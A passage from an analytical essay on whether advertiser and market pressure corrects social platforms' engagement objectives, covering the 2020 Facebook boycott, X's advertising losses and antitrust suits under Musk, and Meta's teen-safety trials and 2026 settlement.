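A company could also join the boycott while still paying Facebook. Lego stopped advertising on Facebook itself but moved some of its ads to Instagram. An activist complained to Hill that many participants "hadn't really stopped advertising through Facebook".

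Smaller companies found it harder to stay away. At DEG, an advertising agency in Kansas, 60% of clients joined the boycott, but four-fifths of those planned to return in August. Facebook and Instagram made up more than a third of the agency's digital spending, and many clients decided they couldn't do without the two platforms during a recession.

Facebook's third-quarter revenue rose by 22% to $21.5 billion. It might have risen by 23% or 24% without the boycott, though any comparison is difficult because the pandemic was pushing small businesses to sell online. The loss was too small to be visible in the accounts. Zuckerberg had reportedly told employees in July that the advertisers would be back "soon enough", and most of them soon returned.

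Investors were briefly more worried. *Should Facebook investors ride out the ad boycott—or cash out?* (Sraders, 2020) reports that Facebook's shares fell by 8% on Friday, June 26, then rose by more than 2% on Monday. Search Engine Land put the initial loss of market value at roughly $60 billion and reported that the shares had fully recovered by the end of July. Bloomberg Intelligence thought the boycott might cost Facebook $250 million in revenue. The initial loss of market value was 240 times that amount, so investors must have feared something larger, such as a boycott that kept growing, or have been reacting partly to other news.

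That Friday, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would label some posts that broke its rules and ban a wider range of hateful content in ads. The timing suggests that pressure from advertisers influenced the decision, even though the lost revenue turned out to be small. The pressure may have had the most effect before anyone knew how little revenue Facebook would lose.

### How the auction fills the gap

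A television channel that loses a big advertiser has to find another buyer for the slot. Facebook's software finds one automatically, because it auctions each opportunity to show someone an ad. In a simplified version of the auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the next-highest bid. (Facebook's real auction also considers how likely the person is to respond to each ad.) Suppose a soft drink maker bids $12 to show its ad a thousand times, a phone company bids $10, a shoe shop $9 and a local gym $5.

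| Who takes part | Winner | Facebook earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Soft drink maker | $10 |
| The soft drink maker leaves | Phone company | $9 |
| The phone company leaves too | Shoe shop | $5 |

When the soft drink maker stops paying $10 for the space, Facebook loses only $1. If the phone company leaves as well, the loss rises to $5. The cost of a boycott therefore depends less on how much the boycotters were spending than on how many other companies want the space and how much they would pay for it. With nine million advertisers, Facebook could usually find another one willing to pay almost as much.

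The auction always fills the boycotters' ad space, but Facebook recovers the lost revenue only if the remaining advertisers spend more or new ones join. A shoe shop with a fixed monthly budget, for example, may respond to lower prices by getting more ads for the same amount, which doesn't replace any of the boycotters' money.

There is some evidence that they did. Madgicx, a company that manages ads for about 20,000 advertisers, told Search Engine Land that its customers' average daily spending on Facebook and Instagram rose from $3.78 million in June to $3.83 million in July. Spending in the last ten days of July was about 8% higher than in the last ten days of June. But Madgicx had been gaining customers since May, so some of the rise may have come from new customers. It also had a commercial interest in saying that Facebook ads were still worth buying.

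### A skincare brand that stayed

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Devaux, 2025) examines how the boycott affected a company that kept advertising. It uses data from an American skincare brand to compare the brand's ads on Facebook and Instagram with those it ran through Microsoft over the same period. From mid-June to the end of August 2020, the price of showing the Facebook and Instagram ads a thousand times fell by 48.6% relative to the Microsoft ads. People also became 18.8% less likely to click on the Facebook and Instagram ads.

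As in the auction example, a fall in price is expected after several high bidders leave. The fall in clicks needs another explanation, and Devaux offers two. People may pay less attention to ads when the posts around them are upsetting, or the sudden loss of many large buyers may have disrupted Facebook's targeting. The share of the brand's ads that Facebook showed to men rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, although the brand was mainly trying to reach women. Devaux also finds support for the first explanation, since ads in the news feed did worse than ads elsewhere on the platforms.

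Devaux also reports that each click became more expensive. His estimate implies an increase of about 80%, which is hard to reconcile with his other results. The cost of a click is the price of showing the ad divided by the rate at which people click. If the price fell by 48.6% and the click rate by 18.8%, a click should have become about 37% cheaper (0.514 / 0.812 ≈ 0.63). He adjusted the click rates to deal with weeks that had no clicks, which may have distorted the comparison. His advice that brands are better off leaving during such a crisis depends partly on this result, so it needs better support.

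On August 19, Facebook announced that it had removed or restricted thousands of pages, groups and accounts with links to violence and conspiracy theories. The brand's prices and click rates then recovered. Devaux attributes the recovery to the bans, noting that ads were still doing badly in the first half of August, after the official boycott had ended. But many boycotters were coming back that month, which would also have pushed up prices. A less publicized change to the rules for groups in September had no measurable effect.

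This is one brand in one industry. Facebook could hardly have reported 22% growth for the quarter if the price of every ad had fallen by nearly half for ten weeks, unless it had also shown far more ads. But the result on clicks raises the possibility that hateful posts make the ads around them less effective, which would give Facebook a reason to demote those posts even when no advertiser complains.

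That reason may not be strong enough. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people whose feeds hid toxic posts saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook. Undoing an 18.8% fall in clicks would give each remaining ad about 23% more clicks, leaving Facebook with roughly 10% fewer clicks overall (0.73 × 1.23 ≈ 0.90). The two studies measured different things in different years, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that better results for advertisers would recover much, but perhaps not all, of what Facebook lost by cleaning up its feed.

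### What the boycott won

The organisers declared victory, pointing to a senior civil rights post at Facebook, a team to study bias in its algorithms, the promise of an independent audit, and the removal of extremist groups such as the Boogaloo movement. In the autumn, Facebook also banned posts that denied the Holocaust. Some of these changes probably reduced hateful material on the site. But Search Engine Land judged that Facebook had not adopted most of the campaign's recommendations, and that some of its commitments had been in progress before the boycott.

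Facebook kept its "meaningful social interactions" score. The closest it came to changing the objective was during the boycott, when staff decided, perhaps partly because of it, to stop counting angry reactions but continue counting comments.

Zuckerberg said that Facebook would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue". He could take that position partly because Facebook was already talking to advertisers through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which brought large advertisers and their agencies together with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. The World Federation of Advertisers, whose members include Unilever and Procter & Gamble, had set up the alliance in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed on Facebook his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and local advertisers responded with a boycott.

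In September 2020, the alliance published common definitions of harmful content. They set a "floor" below which no ads should appear, and sorted sensitive material above it by risk so that each brand could choose how much to accept. The alliance also wanted outside checks on the platforms' figures, which would give advertisers some of the information they lacked. It later published yearly reports from the platforms and judged the platforms partly by how often ads ran beside harmful content. A platform can improve on that measure by moving the ads, without reducing the number of people who see the content.

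Hill compares the two kinds of pressure and finds that Facebook used its work with the alliance to deflect pressure from the boycott. Its executives cited that work as proof that they took advertisers' standards seriously, but did not agree to the campaigners' demands. The alliance's documents treated hate speech as one of many risks to brands, along with piracy, obscenity and spam. Hill finds no sign in them of the campaign's commitment to opposing racism.

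The alliance was still useful to advertisers, and it lasted much longer than the boycott. Facebook eventually said that its rules for all users matched or exceeded the alliance's minimum standards. But the alliance depended on competing companies agreeing on what they would not pay for, and it suspended its work in 2024 after Elon Musk's X sued it, claiming that such agreements were illegal.

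## Twitter under Elon Musk: lost advertisers and a private owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, took it private and later renamed it X. Twitter sold $1.08 billion of advertising in the second quarter of 2022, the last quarter it reported before the sale. In the second quarter of 2026, X sold $367 million, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026). Advertisers have punished X far more heavily than Facebook, which lost perhaps 2% of its revenue in the 2020 boycott. X has nevertheless kept its looser speech rules.

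### What Musk changed

Musk fired Twitter's top executives immediately and half its staff soon after. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes how the rules changed. Within days, Twitter dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and began to demote hateful posts instead of removing them. It then reinstated most of the accounts it had suspended. In 2023 it removed its rules against misgendering transgender people, spreading false information in a crisis and making unverified claims of election fraud.

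X's definition of hateful content otherwise hardly changed, but the penalties became much lighter. X suspended 104,565 accounts for hate speech in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024. It called its new approach "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning people could post hateful content but the recommender would show it to fewer users.

*Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) reports that in 2023 Twitter changed its recommender to show people more posts from Musk and from accounts they didn't follow. It also expanded its payments to popular creators. By then, anyone who bought a subscription could get a blue tick, which had previously marked accounts whose owners' identity Twitter had confirmed.

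Musk has said that X's goal is to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", the time people spend on X without later wishing they hadn't. In a January 2025 post, he complained that negative content was increasing total time but not unregretted time. Unregretted time is a better objective than total time because it excludes the minutes that Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to the impulsive self, but software can measure time much more easily than regret.

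X's published code mostly weights users' on-screen actions. The 2023 version gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and the more recent weights give it ten times, which may be a step towards Musk's stated goal. Of the weights described earlier, the large penalty for a report to the moderators comes closest to measuring regret. But someone who has wasted an evening arguing with strangers has probably written many replies and reported nobody, so the model would learn to show that person more arguments. Epstein found that X tended to amplify posts that conflicted with users' values, which also suggests that the recommender has not reached Musk's goal.

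### How much advertising X lost

X published no accounts while it was private, so the figures for those years are estimates:

| Year | Advertising revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.51 billion | Twitter's accounts |
| 2022 | about $4.3 billion | four times the second quarter's $1.08 billion |
| 2023 | about $2.5 billion | Bloomberg's report of the expected total |
| 2024 | about $1.6 billion | the 2025 estimate minus that year's reported increase |
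| 2025 | about $1.7 billion | twice the first half's $870 million |
| 2026 | about $1.4 billion | twice the first half's $710 million |

The 2022 figure is probably too high, because many large advertisers left in the last two months of that year. Bloomberg published its figure in December 2023, citing a person familiar with the business. The later rows use figures from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns X. These figures are rough and probably a little low, because advertisers usually spend most in the months before Christmas.

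SpaceX reported that X's advertising revenue rose by $116 million in 2025, as quoted in Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026). Advertising revenue then fell by 18% in the first half of 2026. The company blamed a switch to a new system for selling ads, but its finance chief also credited that system with a small rise between the first and second quarters. Both explanations could be true if the switch went badly at first, but neither explains the much larger losses of 2022 to 2024.

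A weak advertising market can't explain X's losses either. Meta's revenue also fell in mid-2022, but its advertising business has grown quickly since. X probably suffered more than Facebook did in 2020 because it had far fewer small advertisers bidding for the space that large brands gave up.

### Did hateful content increase?

Outside researchers can count hateful posts but can't easily tell how many people saw them. In a study that Stray considers the best available, Daniel Hickey and colleagues used software to identify hateful posts up to June 2023 and compared them with a random sample of posts, to allow for changes in overall activity. The number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after the purchase. It had begun to rise before Twitter changed its rules, and it peaked in April 2023 during a row over a beer company's payment to a transgender influencer. Some of the increase therefore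 came from users' reactions to the news or to Musk's arrival.

Musk replied with graphs showing that people were seeing less hate speech than before, but he never published the method behind them. He had some support from the analytics firm Sprinklr, which worked from Twitter's list of more than 300 slurs and found that toxic posts in January and February 2023 received a third as many views as other posts. X later reported that posts it had labelled as hateful received 81% fewer views than ordinary ones.

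Neither figure shows that people saw less hate speech after Musk bought the company. Both compare hateful posts with other posts from the same period, and X's covers only the roughly 700,000 posts it had labelled. Hickey and colleagues found that likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, which suggests that people saw more hate speech. If there were 50% more of these posts, each received about 13% more likes on average (1.70/1.50 ≈ 1.13), whereas demotion should have reduced likes per post. A separate study of antisemitic tweets found no change in likes and retweets per post.

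X has the data to settle the question but has not released it. The company also closed the free service through which academics had collected tweets, and access to a large sample now starts at $42,000 a month. The European Commission has fined X €120 million for withholding data from researchers and for two other breaches of EU law. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had found major brands' ads beside hateful posts. A judge dismissed that case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. Advertisers depend on researchers and campaign groups to learn where their ads appear, so X was making problems harder for advertisers to notice.

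The accuracy of what people shared seems to have changed less. In *Declining information quality under new platform governance*, Özturan, Quintana-Mathé and colleagues (2025) studied a panel of registered US voters on Twitter and a large random sample of tweets, and they describe the change as subtle.

### Who left, and how the others changed

Social Media Today reports that X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, up from 520 million three months earlier but below the 600 million it had claimed for two years. The count may include bots, and SpaceX combines X's users with those of its chatbot, Grok. People now write about 350 million posts a day, compared with the 500 million that X reported in 2023. If X counted posts the same way both times, posting has fallen by 30%, a change that user counts don't measure.

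Serlin and Yorgason used surveys in which the Pew Research Center repeatedly questioned the same Americans between January 2020 and September 2024. They compared people who used Twitter every day in May 2021 with people who used it less or not at all, and measured how each group's answers to 145 political questions changed after Musk bought the company. This difference-in-differences method removes any shift that affected the whole country equally. It is valid only if the two groups' answers would otherwise have changed in parallel, and before the purchase there was no clear sign that Twitter users were becoming more conservative.

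The daily users moved to the right by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. The lower figure is about a third of the gap between men and women on the same questions. They moved most on race, economic fairness and the war in Ukraine, and hardly at all on climate, immigration or abortion. Serlin and Yorgason point out that this broadly matches Musk's own views at the time, which differed from the Republican Party's on climate and abortion. A second survey panel, with 2,171 people, also showed a shift to the right.

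Liberals were much more likely than others to stop using the site, while conservatives were the most likely to start using it. The shift in opinions came from people who stayed. People who had stopped using the site daily by 2024 showed no change on the issues compared with non-users, and the Democrats among them became more hostile to the Republican Party. Mastodon, Bluesky and Meta's Threads competed for people leaving X. The surveys did not track who moved to these sites, although Serlin and Yorgason suggest that many Democrats moved to less politically mixed ones.

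These departures put market pressure on X and limited Musk's influence, because X couldn't persuade people who had left. But they also removed many of the users who would have complained most about the new policies, so a company that judged its policies by how the remaining users behaved would have found less opposition than before.

### Which change did the damage?

The surveys measure the combined effect of everything Musk changed. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of ranking in a randomised experiment published in *Nature*. They assigned X users to either the ranked feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted their political preferences to the right. Both groups used the same site, with the same rules and reinstated accounts, so the ranking must have caused the difference.

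But the experiment compares two feeds that existed after the purchase, so it can't show how much of the effect came from Musk's changes to the ranking. The ranked feed might also have had a different effect with other posts to choose from, and Musk's reinstatements and payments to creators had changed what people were posting.

Ranking probably explains little of the loss of advertisers. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, X alleged in its lawsuit that at least 18 large companies stopped advertising in November and December 2022 and that dozens more cut their spending. By then Twitter had lost half its staff, softened its rules and restored banned accounts, but had not yet made its 2023 ranking changes.

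Musk then gave advertisers further reasons to stay away. At a *New York Times* event in November 2023, he told companies that had stopped advertising to "go fuck yourself". MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) lists that insult among the causes of the decline, along with X's retreat from brand safety and its lawsuits against its customers. No study has separated the effects of these causes.

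X is therefore poor evidence that a bad engagement objective drives advertisers away. It is better evidence about the last step of the argument for self-correction, which is that a company changes course once it knows about the loss and what advertisers dislike, since Musk almost certainly knew both.

### Why the loss did not bring the old rules back

Shareholders would normally demand a new chief executive at a listed company that had lost more than half its advertising revenue. But Musk controlled X and did not have to publish its results. Serlin and Yorgason note that most large social media companies are either private or under their founders' control, and even at Meta, which is listed, shareholders could not have removed Zuckerberg against his will.

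Musk may also have wanted something other than profit. Serlin and Yorgason cite research on a free Israeli newspaper that lost money but seems to have moved the country's politics to the right, as its owner wished. An owner who values influence can accept losing advertising to gain it. The rightward shift among X's users is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it, and Musk may simply have believed that the old rules were unfair. He told investors in 2022 that he expected to make money, and forecast $26.4 billion in revenue by 2028.

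That forecast assumed that advertising would fall to less than half of Twitter's revenue and that subscriptions would bring in $10 billion. Musk predicted 69 million subscribers to the main service by 2025. X had about 4.4 million in March 2026. At $8 a month each, they would pay about $420 million a year.

X also sells access to its data. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), subscription revenue from X and Grok rose by $365 million in 2025, and data licensing revenue rose by $88 million. Together these increases make up for only about a sixth of the $2.8 billion a year in advertising that X has lost since 2021.

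The mergers did more to protect X from the loss of advertisers. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. X became part of an AI business with much larger costs and ambitions. It provides that business with an audience as well as revenue, since 117 million people a month were using Grok's features by March 2026. The AI business spent $7.7 billion on equipment and other capital projects in the first quarter of 2026. X's advertising revenue fell by $160 million over six months, which is about 2% of that spending.

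SpaceX's AI business generated $818 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Going by Techdirt's figures, X's ads supplied about $343 million of this, or 42%. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* reports that the AI business loses billions of dollars a year, while SpaceX's most profitable division is Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public, so investors can again see what X earns from ads. But people who buy the shares for the rockets, the satellites or the AI have little reason to demand stricter moderation on X.

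X has made some concessions. Its software keeps ads away from posts it considers unsafe for brands, and in July 2024 it rejoined the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. These steps addressed what appeared next to ads but did not change X's rules on speech. A month after rejoining, X sued the alliance's parent body.

The argument that bad objectives need no outside remedy depends on financial losses changing what a company does, and an owner who can afford the losses doesn't have to change anything. A defender of markets could say that the market still worked as it should, because Musk lost a lot of money by making a choice that many customers disliked. Some users also preferred the new X.

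### X takes its advertisers to court

In July 2024, the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives accused the alliance of organising companies to withhold money from X and other outlets it disfavoured. X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, which ran the alliance, on August 6. It also sued several advertisers, and the list of defendants grew to include Mars, Nestlé, CVS, Lego and Shell. X claimed that an illegal boycott had cost it billions of dollars. The federation replied that the alliance's standards were voluntary and that each member decided for itself where to advertise.

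Two days later, the alliance said it would stop work because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). No judge had yet considered X's claims, but X had already ended the main forum in which large advertisers negotiated with platforms.

On March 26, 2026, Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed X's suit, holding that its allegations would not amount to an antitrust claim even if they were true. X had not alleged that the advertisers were trying to help a rival platform corner the market, or that they tried to stop anyone else from buying ads on X. According to MediaPost, she concluded that they had simply chosen not to advertise there themselves.

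X appealed, and the federation settled before the appeal was decided. In its statement, WFA (2026), the federation promised that it "will not form or restart GARM", the alliance, "or a similar initiative", but the other terms are secret. X continued its case against ten advertisers, calling their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott". In August the US Department of Justice took X's side, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports that Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold Boyle's ruling. By early November 2026, there was no sign of a decision.

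The Federal Trade Commission has put pressure on the advertising agencies that buy space for most big brands. In 2025 it allowed Omnicom to buy a rival agency, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion. The main condition, the FTC announced, is that Omnicom may not withhold clients' ads from a publisher because of the publisher's political views unless an individual client expressly tells it to.

In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018. The complaint said they worked through the alliance and another trade body to set a common "Brand Safety Floor" that could make sites carrying "misinformation" ineligible for ads. The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. A sixth agency, Havas, later accepted a similar order, which the FTC says the court has approved. The six largest agencies are now all under orders that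 restrict such agreements.

### Is a joint boycott discipline or collusion?

The argument that boycotts are legitimate rests on each company's freedom to choose where it advertises. If one brand may leave a site because of what appears there, it seems odd to forbid a hundred from leaving for the same reason. Advertisers also gain no obvious commercial advantage over each other by avoiding X. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk’s Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* agrees with Boyle that X showed almost no evidence that anyone benefited improperly. It adds that courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech stops the government from helping to suppress political boycotts.

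But antitrust law treats an agreement among buyers differently from separate decisions by each buyer. Large buyers who act together can damage a seller that none of them could damage alone. In a brief supporting X, Yun (2026) argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, they directly harm the company they bargain with, whether or not one of its rivals is involved. The FTC adds that shared minimum standards also hurt advertisers, because agencies stop competing to offer each client the standards that suit it best.

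The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, argues in a brief supporting neither side that Boyle combined two separate questions: whether X suffered the kind of loss that antitrust law covers, and whether the alleged boycott harmed competition (American Antitrust Institute, *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*). The institute thinks X's allegations are sufficient on the first question and takes no view on the second.

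If the alliance had been holding back companies that wanted to advertise on X, many should have returned after it closed in August 2024. X's advertising revenue rose by roughly 7% in 2025, then fell by 18% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that most of the missing advertisers had their own reasons for staying away. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agencies' alleged agreement may have outlasted the alliance. The small recovery in 2025 is also hard to interpret, since X had threatened to add companies to its lawsuit if they didn't advertise.

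Whichever side is right about the law, a platform loses more when advertisers leave together, because an ad auction can easily replace one advertiser but not a large group. Under the FTC's orders, a company can still tell its agency to keep its ads off X, but the agencies can no longer agree on a common standard. The forum where their clients discussed one has also closed, so a repeat of the 2020 boycott is now less of a threat to a platform with many advertisers.

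## Teenagers' time on Instagram, the trials and the 2026 settlement

Advertisers left X over the posts that appeared beside their ads, but they have no such reason to object to the hours teenagers spend on Instagram. The market will correct an objective that keeps teenagers on an app too long only if they leave or the company finds that their extra hours aren't worth having. In August 2026, a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury that those hours were worth little. Six days later, Meta settled with most US states and accepted court-enforced limits on teenagers' time on the app.

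### Time as a goal

Time used to be an explicit target. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 internal email that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent". State lawyers put the email before a federal court in Oakland, California. In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, Zuckerberg said that he had at first set employees goals for increasing teenagers' time, but that the company had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). That roughly fits when Facebook switched to "meaningful social interactions".

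A later document fits less well. In Los Angeles, Mark Lanier, the lawyer for a young woman suing Meta and Google, showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). That is a 15% increase in three years. Lanier contrasted the milestones with Zuckerberg's assurance to Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend on the app.

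Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable. He may have been right that a milestone is different from a goal. A company can forecast how long people will spend on its app, to plan ad sales for example, without rewarding any team for increasing that time. The milestones don't show whether managers rejected software changes that would have reduced time spent, which would be much better evidence of what Instagram was trying to increase.

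Lanier then asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered, then said that this could be true but didn't apply to Instagram. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that it is true of social media in general, since they attribute 31% of use to self-control problems. If that share held for Instagram, people would rather not have spent about 14 of the 46 minutes, and Meta's proxy would count all 14 as value.

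### What Meta knew about young users

The Oakland court also saw an internal study called "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", which examined use among children aged roughly 10 to 12. California's lawyer, Megan O'Neill, told jurors that Meta had found it was better for the company when children started younger. Instagram bars children under 13, but documents Lanier showed in Los Angeles included an estimate of more than four million underage users.

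Meta also had evidence about harm. In 2021 it surveyed 13- to 15-year-olds about a single week on Instagram. Of those who answered, 27% had witnessed bullying, 21% had compared themselves unfavourably with others, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm. These figures are alarming, but they don't measure the effect of the engagement objective, because some of these harms, such as unwanted messages from strangers, can happen whether Instagram ranks the feed by engagement or by date.

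Both sides in Oakland cited a survey of how teenagers felt after using Meta's apps. The states pointed to the one in five who felt worse, and Meta to the 41% who felt positive. Paul Schmidt, Meta's lawyer, said there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' social media use and lower well-being. Zuckerberg had said much the same in Los Angeles, where Lanier confronted him with an internal document that referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep.

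Tennessee's own expert gave Meta's argument some support. Parker Huston, a psychologist who treats children, testified that there wasn't enough research to say whether any single feature, such as infinite scrolling or notifications, causes depression or anxiety, according to MLex (2026). He added that he wasn't saying the effect was zero. He also said that teenagers often tell him they can't put down their phones, but that he would laugh if one blamed a bad day on push notifications.

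Huston's joke points to a reason the market may not fix this. If researchers can't tell which feature harms teenagers, or how much, teenagers are unlikely to work it out and close their accounts. Greater scientific uncertainty strengthens Meta's defence in court and gives us less reason to expect users to punish a harmful design.

Meta could have measured the harm itself. Arturo Bejar, whose 2021 email to Zuckerberg warned of a gap between Meta's figures and users' experiences, was the states' first witness in Oakland. "This is a company that is incredible at taking a metric and reducing it," he said. In another email shown to jurors, he told Chris Cox, the chief product officer, that young people were suffering harm at "extraordinarily high rates". Bejar has testified against Meta in three trials, so he is hardly neutral, but the survey figures came from Meta.

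### Do longer sessions pay?

At the Tennessee trial, Meta gave the best defence yet of the idea that its commercial interests protect teenagers. The state accused Meta of deliberately making Instagram addictive and deceiving the public about it. Meta's first witness, on August 20, was Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product. She said it was a "misconception" that Meta earns more when people spend longer on Instagram, because people who open the app for a few minutes see more ads, and fresher ones, than they would after half an hour, when the ads have become "stale". She said teenagers matter even less to Meta's earnings, because they bring in about 2% of revenue. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* summarises her testimony as a claim that protecting children also protects the company's profits.

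Lyons's point about ads is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one she drew. Suppose that a user's first ten minutes in a session earn Instagram 5 cents, the next ten earn 3 cents and the ten after that earn 2 cents. (These figures are invented.)

| Pattern of use in a day | Total time | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-minute session | 10 minutes | 5 cents |
| One 30-minute session | 30 minutes | 10 cents |
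| Three 10-minute sessions | 30 minutes | 15 cents |

Later ads in a session are worth less, as Lyons said, but the half-hour session still earns twice as much as the ten-minute one. Extra time would fail to raise revenue only if the later ads earned nothing, or if a long session today made the user less likely to come back tomorrow. Falling ad values give Instagram a reason to prefer several short visits to one long one.

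Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company's goal was to increase teenagers' "sessions" rather than their time in the app, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. He admitted that their time in the app had also been rising.

Sessions could be a better objective than time, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people open the app more deliberately than they stay on it. But the model leaves out habit, and a teenager who checks Instagram between every lesson, or because her phone buzzed, isn't deliberating much. A team that wants sessions would prefer twenty two-minute visits to one forty-minute visit in the evening, though the twenty visits would probably disrupt her schoolwork more.

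Lyons also said that many features of Teen Accounts, the more restrictive accounts that Instagram introduced for under-18s in 2024, reduce the time teenagers spend on the app. This is an example of a platform accepting less use. However, the states had sued in October 2023, after an investigation that began in 2021, so Meta was already under legal pressure when it introduced the accounts.

Meta's financial results can't show who is right, because teenagers bring in so little revenue. Advertising revenue reached $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and in the third quarter it was 26% higher than a year earlier. A supporter of Lyons could cite these figures as evidence that Teen Accounts had done no damage, while a critic could attribute the growth to people watching far more video on Instagram. If every teenager had left, Meta would have lost about 2% of its revenue, which it would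 have recovered in about a month at that rate of growth. Investors who watch only revenue therefore have almost no chance of noticing a problem with how Instagram treats teenagers.

### What a teenager is worth later

Zuckerberg put teenagers' share of advertising revenue at less than 1%, even lower than Lyons did. Such small figures suggest that Meta could protect teenagers at very little cost. They also make it harder to explain why Meta ever made "teen time spent" a company goal.

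The retention study suggests that the answer lies in what teenagers earn Instagram once they grow up. To use invented figures again, suppose a girl joins at 13 and earns Instagram $20 a year until she is 18, then $250 a year for the next ten years. She brings in $100 as a teenager and $2,500 as a young adult. If stricter limits made her even 5% less likely to become an adult user, Instagram would expect to lose $125, more than it earned from her as a teenager.

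Planning for the long term usually makes a company more likely to correct a bad objective, but it can have the opposite effect when the users are teenagers. A company planning for the 2030s has good reason to form their habits early, while one that cared only about this quarter would have little reason to pursue them.

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he doesn't care about "the next quarter or so" and that people need to have a good experience for the platform to last. If a good experience keeps teenagers on Instagram into adulthood, Meta's long-term interest would lead it to protect them. The retention study doesn't rule this out. Children who start at 11 may stay longer because they were keener to begin with, and O'Neill, who described the study to the jury, was arguing against Meta. But if early users do stay the longest, Meta won't learn from its retention figures that starting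 young harms them.

### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

Juries found against Meta on two consecutive days in March 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 for each violation. The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about addiction and the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. On August 6, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm and limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month. These dates and figures are from PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that also reviewed the later settlement clause by clause.

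On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a plaintiff whom the court identified only as Kaley. Meta owed $4.2 million of this and Google $1.8 million. The owners of TikTok and Snapchat had settled with her days before the trial. Kaley said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and her lawyer said she had spent as much as 16 hours on Instagram in one day. Meta and Google blamed her difficulties on her home life and said that her medical records mentioned social media only once.

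Meta took in $4.2 million in advertising revenue about every nine minutes in the second quarter. The danger to the company was the number of similar cases. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won that amount, Meta would owe $12.6 billion. The actual total would differ because many would lose or settle for less. One jury's view of one young woman also doesn't establish how Instagram affects teenagers in general. Rossini (2026) notes in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that Meta is challenging the judgments in both states.

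Meta's older legal protections were also weakening. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law doesn't protect Meta from claims about the design of its products. In August, a federal judge held that personalised feeds for minors aren't protected speech. Lawyers could now base claims on the recommender instead of the posts it showed.

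The Oakland trial opened on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the case for a coalition of 29 states. They estimated Meta's realistic exposure at around $200 billion, roughly ten months of its advertising revenue. The widely circulated figure of $1.4 trillion was a theoretical maximum that Meta had calculated in a court filing. Meta's shares fell 4.4% on the first day, and the company settled eight days later.

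### What the judgment requires

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a consent judgment on August 26, so a court can enforce it. Meta denies wrongdoing. The judgment covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are outside it, News From The States reports, although Texas reached its own agreement with Meta. The main terms for users under 18 are:

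- **Time limit.** Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, unless a parent agrees to more. Messaging doesn't count, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes.
- **Night block.** No access between midnight and 6am, except to messages and settings.
- **Notifications.** Most stay silent during school hours and from 10pm to 7am.
- **Pauses.** A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and interruptions after 60 and 90 minutes in a day.
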